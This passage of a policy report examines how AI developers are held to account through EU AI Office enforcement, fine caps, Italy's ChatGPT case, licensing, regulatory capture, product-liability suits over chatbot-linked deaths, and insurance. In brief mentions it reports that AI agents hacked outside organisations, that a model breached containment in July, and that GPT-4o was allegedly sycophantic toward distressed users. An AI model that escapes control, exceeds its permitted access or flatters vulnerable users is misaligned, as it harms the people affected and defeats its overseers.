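The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including firms that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can be fined if it ignores that one.

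OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen said leading providers were asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't escape. If lawyers are right that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, the Commission may obtain a full account of what went wrong but have no rule under which to penalise the companies.

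As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any compulsory evaluation, order to change or withdraw a general-purpose model, or fine under these powers. Four months is too short to expect a fine. Christoph notes that the Commission's first proceedings against large platforms under the Digital Services Act, its online platform law, produced no fines in their first year. The case against X, opened in December 2023, led to a €120 million fine two years later. The AI Office can be judged sooner and more fairly on whether it follows up on unsatisfactory answers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, has already urged the office to be more active and complained that the EU learned of the July breach from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

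### Fines set against revenue

The American laws cap penalties at a fixed sum per violation whatever the company's size, while the EU's cap rises with it.

| Annual revenue | California, per violation ($1 million) | New York and Illinois, later violations ($3 million) | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million, or about 3% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3%, or $150 million |
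| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 3%, or $1.5 billion |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian maximum of $1 million per violation. The company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

A fine's deterrent effect also depends on the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a month of extra safety tests would cost a developer $100 million in lost profit, and the developer expects a 50% chance of a penalty if it skips them. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping the tests more expensive, on average, than running them. California would have to prove more than 200 violations to impose a penalty that large. The EU's maximum fine exceeds $200 million for any company with revenue above about $6.7 billion.

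These fines are maximums, and authorities rarely impose them. A company that loses a case in California could also face private lawsuits and worried customers. Still, on any plausible assumptions, the Californian penalty is too small to change a large developer's decision by itself. A legislature could fix this by replacing the fixed sum with a percentage of revenue, without copying the rest of the AI Act.

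### ChatGPT in Italy, from the first order to the appeal

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has pursued a case against the generative AI provider OpenAI through to appeal. On March 20, 2023, a software bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details to other users. Ten days later, the Garante issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

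The Garante then listed the changes OpenAI had to make. OpenAI published more information about its use of data, gave people in Europe a form to object to training on their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the order.

The Garante took much longer to decide on a penalty. It sent OpenAI its formal allegations in January 2024 and announced its decision that December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, breached its transparency duties, failed to report the March 2023 bug to the authority and failed to provide for age checks. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy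 during the period. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, about three years after the case began.

The quick, provisional order led OpenAI to change the product, whereas the fine came 21 months after the events and was overturned in court. One case can't prove that orders generally work better than fines. The threat of a fine may have helped persuade OpenAI to negotiate in April 2023, and a temporary ban is a crude measure that also deprived Italians of a useful service. But a regulator with limited staff might reasonably conclude that the power to stop a practice for a few weeks is more useful than the power to impose a large fine years later. The AI Office's interim measures give it a similar power.

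The case also shows that jurisdiction can shift during an investigation. OpenAI opened its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian case, which made the Irish authority its lead supervisor under EU data-protection law. The Garante therefore sent its file to the Irish authority for any continuing infringements. Christoph considers the AI Act's centralised enforcement an improvement on this system, in which 27 countries' authorities have different resources and habits.

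### A new agency or the regulators that exist

The Italian case did not require an AI law, and other authorities have also applied older laws to generative AI. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas used consumer law against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool that drafts summaries of patients' conditions, alleging that the company had exaggerated the tool's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy and what harms the tool could cause. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, after sexualised images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

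Supporters of leaving AI to existing regulators argue that its harms depend on how it is used. A pharmacy regulator, for example, knows which doses are dangerous, already inspects pharmacies, and can discipline a pharmacy that removes human review. They add that a new agency would have to learn medicine, banking and education, and that companies would have to satisfy two sets of regulators.

The argument has merit, but the pharmacy regulator has no authority over the developer and couldn't tell whether the model itself was badly tested. Some dangers, including a model's escape from its developer's control, also aren't specific to any one industry. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and if ten regulators each hire two of them, none may have a team large enough to do the work.

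The AI Act combines the two approaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions for systems whose provider built the underlying model. National authorities enforce these rules for most other systems, and the EU's data-protection supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. This division seems right in principle, because it assigns scarce experts to the models and leaves most uses to people closer to them. But it also creates more room for disputes over which regulator is responsible. If a software firm builds a pharmacy assistant on another company's model, the AI Office is responsible for the model, a national authority for the notice telling customers they are talking to a machine, and health and privacy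 regulators for much of the rest.

The national part of the scheme is also behind schedule. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but according to Gao, only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. A specialist agency can't make up for the missing authorities, because it has no power over most of the uses they are supposed to supervise.

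### Permission before release

The bodies described so far act mainly after a company has decided to release a model. Under prior approval, the company would need the government's permission before releasing it, as drug makers do before selling a new drug. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an agency of this kind in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), and members of Congress have since drafted federal licensing bills.

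Prior approval makes the most sense when the harm would be irreversible. The AI Office can order the recall of a model that runs on the provider's own computers, and the provider can comply within hours. But if the provider has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that a recall can't retrieve. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people, so fines can't deter such harm in proportion to the damage either.

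The drawback of licensing is delay. Suppose a review holds up a release for two months, which costs the developer and its users $2 billion, and would catch half of the models that would otherwise cause a $100 billion disaster. If p is the chance that a given model is one of these, the review saves p × 0.5 × $100 billion on average, which exceeds $2 billion only if p is above 4%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold is 0.4%. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about licensing because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

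Licensing officials would also have to settle what to check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A drug regulator can ask for clinical trials of a well-understood design, but an AI licensing office would have to decide what counts as adequate evidence of safety while experts still disagree. It might refuse too much or, under pressure, approve nearly everything. An agency that approves only releases would also miss the models that companies keep for their own use, including the prototype in the July breach.

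The United States briefly tried something close to withholding permission. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*). The department lifted the controls within weeks, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

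With a single letter, the government took a leading model off the market in a day and apparently got the developer to strengthen its safeguards. The speed was impressive, but the procedure was poor. The government did not publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so other developers couldn't tell what they should avoid. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The EU's interim measures at least require urgency and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law. An official who can withhold permission without meeting either condition can easily use that power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

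### Expertise and pay

Oversight bodies need staff who understand the systems they supervise. Pisonero Hernández reports that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but by this comparison the safety unit would have to grow about fourfold. The amendments of July 2026 also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise.

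Recruitment is difficult because governments compete with the companies they regulate. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what a frontier developer can offer. Public bodies can attract people who care about the work, but many will leave after a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, says the Commission is trying to fill the gap with a panel of scientists and specialised AI safety firms. The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, and held a special meeting on October 9 about models that escape control (European Commission). Part-time advisers can tell the Office which questions to ask, but they are a poor substitute for staff who follow one developer for months.

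Because the Office has so few people, its choice of priorities matters a great deal. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend its enforcement resources only on hacking and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the Office to avoid niche concerns and work closely with online platform regulators. The July breach makes either course harder, since a regulator would have to justify focusing elsewhere after such an event.

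### Political control

CAISI's recent history is the clearest warning about political control. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in August that the department had ousted Burns after four days, and that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's statement that it had decided to go in another direction before Burns had finished joining. The department then appointed Chris Fall, who resigned in July (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has run it since.

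In November ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would be of little use to the public if the centre didn't publish its results.

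Political pressure can also affect enforcement agencies. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, from selling a service that generated customer reviews. A year later, under a new administration, it set the order aside, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. Europe faces pressure from abroad. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi he was worried that the US government would treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates with the United States on trade, so officials deciding on a fine may have to consider tariffs.

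The usual remedy for political interference is an independent agency, whose head serves a fixed term and whose budget doesn't need the government's approval each year. This weakens democratic control, because voters can't remove officials whose judgement about risk they reject. A duty to publish test results and reasons for decisions would constrain elected governments less and still make political interference easier to see.

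### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it to their benefit, for instance by keeping out competitors. A licensing system for AI could keep out start-ups that may be unable to afford the cost of months of paperwork, which a large developer can cover. The revenue and computing thresholds in the state laws reduce this danger by exempting small firms from most duties.

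Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, thirteen mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are opinions from a small group, so they are useful for deciding where to look for capture but don't measure how much there is. Still, they suggest that a rule against gifts would leave most of the problem unaddressed. An agency that learns about models mainly from the companies that build them may adopt those companies' view of the risks without anyone intending it.

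The movement of staff between policy work and AI developers makes this more likely. According to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one of its contributors has moved to the Californian office that receives incident reports, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. The one now at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped to lead the expert panel whose recommendations shaped SB 53. At least two members of the EU's scientific panel, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, once worked at OpenAI. Although none of this shows that anyone did a company a favour, officials who hope for a job at a developer may be reluctant to antagonise it, and those who have left one may give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

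Hiring officials from AI companies can create conflicts of interest, but excluding them may be worse. Someone who has trained frontier models knows which test results a company would rather not show, and an agency without that expertise would have to rely on what companies tell it. Former employees can also be a developer's harshest critics, as the 2024 open letter showed. A long ban on moving between government and industry would mostly deter good recruits, who could earn more by never joining the government. It seems better to keep officials away from cases that involve a recent employer, publish their interests, as the Commission does for its panel, and require a shorter waiting period before they join a company they have supervised.

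Dividing power among several bodies is another protection, because a company would have to win over all of them. Italy's Garante could act against OpenAI whatever US officials thought. But dividing power also duplicates work and creates conflicting demands, and it fails as a protection if every body waits for another to act first. Members of the public can use an online tool to complain to the AI Office about systems it supervises, but the Office decides whether to pursue the complaint.

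## Liability and the courts

Anyone with a plausible claim that a company harmed them can sue it without waiting for a regulator to take up the complaint. The company must then respond, hand over evidence and obey the judgment. However, courts usually act only after the harm, and the claimant has to prove the case.

### Four grounds for a claim

Most claims against AI companies rest on negligence, product liability, consumer protection or copyright. The details vary between countries and between American states.

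| Ground | What the claimant must prove | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused harm | Damages |
| Product liability | The product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the defect caused harm; under strict liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness | Damages |
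| Consumer protection | The company's statements or practices were deceptive or unfair; a state usually need not prove that they injured anyone | Penalties, refunds, changes in conduct |
| Copyright | The claimant owns a work and the company copied it; the company may answer that the copying was fair use | Damages, in the US often within a fixed range per work; destruction of copies |

In the pharmacy example, the customer would have a fairly easy negligence claim against the pharmacy for switching off the human check. A claim against the developer would be harder, because the court would have to compare its conduct with that of a reasonable developer, and the field has few settled practices. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe design choices in frontier models as "more art than science". An expert witness would struggle to say how many dosing questions a careful developer would test the system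 on before release.

Strict product liability avoids that comparison, but only if a chatbot is a product. If a court treats it as a service or as expression, the well-developed and severe rules for products may not apply (George Mason University, 2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

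### Defect and causation

A single bad answer doesn't prove that a model is defective, since a model that gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers may still be safer than a tired pharmacist. American courts commonly ask whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, or whether a safer design was feasible. For a model, both questions depend on error rates that the developer is best placed to know.

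Claimants can sometimes cite a model's predecessor as evidence that refusing was feasible. In a suit over a teenager's fatal overdose, the family says earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave him more direct guidance and tailored its replies to his history of drug use (eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*). OpenAI could reply that refusing can also cause harm, because someone who takes the drug anyway gets no warning about dangerous combinations. The family must also show that the answers made a difference to his death, which reportedly involved kratom, Xanax and alcohol.

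Causation is especially hard to prove when a product increases a risk that already existed. Suppose that among every 10,000 people in a certain state of distress, 10 would die by suicide within a year without a chatbot and 14 would die if they used one. The chatbot causes four of the 14 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 29%. A civil claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. On these figures alone, all 14 families would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the four deaths. A court could instead award each family 29% of its damages, so that the total award matched the harm the chatbot caused. American courts have done something similar when several companies sold the same harmful drug and nobody could tell which company's pills a patient had taken.

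Families suing over chatbots have better evidence than statistics, because the chat logs record the model's messages to the particular person involved and that person's replies. Someone who blames a factory's pollution for a cancer has no comparable record.

### What discovery brings out

In an American lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to demand the other's documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. These documents can include internal emails, abandoned test results and warnings from staff, which developers would rarely put in a system card or volunteer to an auditor.

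Evidence in the authors' case against Anthropic showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. A federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright suits that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against it. OpenAI had objected that this invaded users' privacy.

Courts can also act quickly in an emergency. On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Within days a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked and to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

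The public may see little of what discovery produces. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, and most cases settle before lawyers can read the documents aloud at trial. Discovery is also expensive, and companies that expect it may tell their staff to put less in writing.

### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT went from homework assistant to "suicide coach", Courthouse News reported. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, and adds a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if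 that is true, a jury could find the design defective because the conversations continued.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could hardly test the claim about internal warnings without discovery.

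In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brings together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco so that one judge can handle their shared questions. In April a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss a separate case in favour of a related one in state court. He wrote that federal courts frequently decide negligence and product liability questions, "especially about new technology", according to Hagens Berman, the plaintiffs' law firm. The ruling let the case proceed in federal court but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

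More families sued OpenAI in October, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on December 1, reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Percy and d'Avila Garcez mention a ruling against Meta and YouTube over addictive platforms that harmed a young user's mental health. The families can take some encouragement from it because it suggests that a court will examine how software is designed to hold attention, although a chatbot, unlike those platforms, also writes what the user reads.

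State governments have brought an easier kind of case. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states cite the company's age rating for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Because the alleged wrong is the claim itself, the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A company can reduce this risk by promising less, but that does not make children any safer.

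The complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about the July breach, and Iowa adds a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. California officials had decided that the breach fell outside their state's frontier law, but a court in another state may now examine the same events under different law.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, but not on pirated ones (JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

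The settlement pays about $3,000 per work, which implies roughly 500,000 works. American copyright law sets damages for ordinary infringement at $750 or more per work and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a trial might have cost Anthropic between $375 million and $75 billion. The authors didn't have to prove that the copying had lost them any sales. This explains much of the difference between their case and the families' cases, where causation is the main dispute.

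Under the other terms, described in the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The authors give up only claims about its past acquisition and copying of the listed works, so they can still sue over what its models produce. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of November 23, more than two years after the suit began.

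The settlement made Anthropic pay for how it obtained books, but it set no precedent on training, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. If other courts follow Alsup, a developer that buys one copy of each book may owe authors nothing more.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks and on the companies' own statements that AI could someday destroy humanity.

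The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. They must have lost money or property themselves, though the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The plaintiffs must identify a law that these practices break or persuade the judge that the practices are unfair. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day, no defendant had responded and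 no court had ruled.

An injunction could prevent a catastrophe that no company could pay for afterwards. But a judge without technical staff would be making a decision that legislatures have avoided, and the order wouldn't bind developers that the plaintiffs had not sued. A complete halt therefore seems unlikely. The suit could still matter if it survives the first motions, because the plaintiffs might obtain the companies' internal assessments of the danger through discovery. The suit also gives executives a reason to stop warning about catastrophe in public.

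### Two European directives

Most EU countries have no close equivalent to American discovery. The EU's 1985 product liability rules also left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files.

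Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, and the directive also makes a defect and causation easier to prove. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole amount from any of them and doesn't have to work out each company's share of the blame.

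Developers still have defences. In most member states they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help the maker of a model with unexpected abilities. They may also argue that a wrong answer is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product (a column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes). The new directive doesn't treat information as a product either, so European courts may face much the same dispute as American ones over whether the fault lies in the software or in its output.

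The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue over such harms when a company was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between the company's fault and the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it didn't expect agreement on it. People who suffer such harms must therefore rely mainly on national law, which differs across the EU's 27 countries.

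### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) provides the usual framework for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. It compares them on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it may escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm knows more than officials do. AI developers usually know more about their own models, but they know less about how a pharmacy, for example, uses them. An intelligence agency may know more than a developer about who would misuse a model. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A firm that underestimates a risk will take too little care even if it expects to pay for every accident.

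Whether a firm can pay for the harm it causes depends on its size and the kind of harm. A large developer can compensate the family of someone who took a wrong dose, and Anthropic was able to agree to pay $1.5 billion, but no developer could cover the damage from a pandemic. Many deployers are so small that one serious injury could bankrupt them.

Some harms from generative AI will never lead to a lawsuit. The victim of a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, and a million people who each lose an hour to bad advice have little reason to sue. Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages. If only one victim in four sues successfully, damages of four times the harm restore the firm's incentive to prevent it, provided the firm can pay them.

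Liability costs less to run than regulation because the legal system spends money mainly when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator also has to supervise careful firms. But each case can be expensive. In the Anthropic settlement, the administrators sent notices to nearly 595,000 people. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them about $102 million, or 6.8% of the fund. OpenAI now faces many of the same claims in nine state courts at once.

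Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Under his criteria, courts should largely handle harm from wrong doses, and regulators should handle the risk of engineered pandemics. Deaths linked to chatbots fall in between because the developer can pay and the family knows whom to sue, but causation is hard to prove.

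### A precaution that liability does not induce

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, y the firm's assets and q the chance that victims sue. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. The firm minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), because it pays only if victims sue and can't lose more than it owns.

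Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm, and can pay $50 billion. A precaution that costs $0.6 billion a year would halve the chance. If victims always sue, the expected yearly losses are as follows:

| Whose loss | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The firm, under strict liability | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
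| The firm, under negligence | $0.5 billion | $0 | $0.5 billion |
| The firm, with full insurance priced by risk | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The precaution costs $0.6 billion and benefits society by $1 billion, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, however, the firm gains only $0.25 billion from the precaution and will not take it. The firm would need assets of at least $120 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. If victims had only an even chance of suing successfully, the firm's gain would fall to $0.125 billion.

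A real firm might take the precaution anyway, because its managers care about their reputation or about people's lives. But the example shows why lawsuits alone are a weak protection against catastrophe, because once the harm exceeds $50 billion, the firm pays no more even if the harm quadruples.

Shavell finds that firms should usually face both a safety rule and liability. A rule that fits the average firm is too lax for the most dangerous ones, and the fear of lawsuits can lead those firms to do more than the rule requires. This benefit disappears if a firm can pay for too little of the harm it causes or is too unlikely to be sued.

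### Strict liability

Some reformers want strict liability for frontier developers, as American law imposes on people who use explosives. Courts would then not have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Developers would also pay for harm that no precaution could have prevented, which would give them a reason both to make each model safer and to release fewer risky ones.

However, strict liability doesn't increase what a firm can pay. Negligence works better in the example because a firm that takes the required precaution owes nothing, which saves it $0.5 billion. A precaution costing $0.4 billion would therefore be worthwhile for the firm under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions to require, and for frontier models it often won't.

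The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed combining strict liability with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, since the firm can still pay for the smaller ones. Suppose the same precaution also halves a 5% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident. To make up the missing $0.35 billion of incentive, the court would have to award $14 billion for that accident (0.35 ÷ 0.025), made up of $1 billion in compensation and $13 billion in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a judge would probably reduce the award.

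A broader objection is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, especially when society gains more from it than the firm does. They would have regulators set safety standards in advance and let compliance reduce or remove liability. Safe harbours are based on the same reasoning. The objection is strongest for a small firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's model, because one mistaken verdict could put it out of business.

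### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive that the firm loses because its assets are limited. At a fair price, cover for the full $200 billion costs $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so the firm would spend $0.6 billion on the precaution to save $1 billion in premiums. It would not buy that much cover voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and most of the premium would pay for other people's losses.

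This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer took the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than when its own $50 billion was at stake. An insurer might require an audit or inspect incident records, but the most useful incident reports go to officials in confidence.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks, because they set prices from past losses and there is no record of AI catastrophes. They also rely on customers having accidents at different times, whereas one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of deployers in the same week. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

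The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each reactor operator buys private insurance and must also pay into a shared pool after a serious accident at any operator's plant. A shared pool for AI developers would give them a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But the nuclear operators' insurance and pool together cover about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the harm in the example. The operators owe nothing beyond that, so victims or taxpayers would have to bear the rest.

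## Strengths, costs and conflicts of the mechanisms side by side

Many accountability mechanisms depend on others, and some conflict. For example, an insurer needs an audit or an incident record to identify careful developers before it can charge them less. The table compares the mechanisms by who must answer, to whom, about what, on what evidence and with what consequences. The ratings "weak", "medium" and "strong" are judgements about current practice, not measurements.

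| Mechanism | Who answers | To whom | About what | Proof | Consequence | When | Who pays | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Developers, some deployers | The public | Tests, data, risks | Weak: the company's word | Weak: bad press, lost contracts | Mostly at release | The company | No reader has the power to act |
| Ethical practice | Staff and managers | Senior management | The company's own rules | Medium: full access, but an interested judge | Weak: management can waive the rule | During development | The company | The company reinterprets or drops the rule |
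| Boards and employee reports | Management | Directors, trustees, officials | Releases, hidden dangers | Medium: inside knowledge, often partial | Medium: a blocked release or an investigation | At any time | The company; employees risk their careers | Managers withhold information or retaliate |
| Incident reports | Developers | An authority | Listed events | Weak: a short account by the company | Weak alone | Hours or days after discovery | The company and a small office | The event falls outside the definition |
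| Independent audits | Developers | An auditor, then its readers | Stated criteria | Medium: depends on access | Weak alone: a bad report | Usually yearly | The audited company | Vague criteria or a lenient auditor |
| Public oversight bodies | Developers and deployers | A regulator | Legal duties, sometimes the model | Strong with compulsory access, otherwise weak | Strong with orders and large fines | Before or after release | Taxpayers, sometimes industry fees | Too few staff, powers or both |
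| Liability | Any company with a plausible claim against it | A court | A particular harm or false claim | Strong: documents and sworn testimony | Strong, up to what the company owns | Usually years after the harm | Both sides | The claimant can't prove causation |

### Grades that a reader might dispute

Ethical practice is graded "weak" on consequences because a company that breaks its own rule usually faces none, unless a law like SB 53 has turned the rule into a legal duty. The grade doesn't cover managers' ability to stop a training run overnight, which outsiders rarely have.

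Audits get "medium" for proof because auditors' access to models varies widely. An Illinois auditor may never get access to the model, while the European Commission's evaluators can demand a model's weights. Paying auditors from a central pool and rechecking their work, as in Gujarat, would justify a higher grade.

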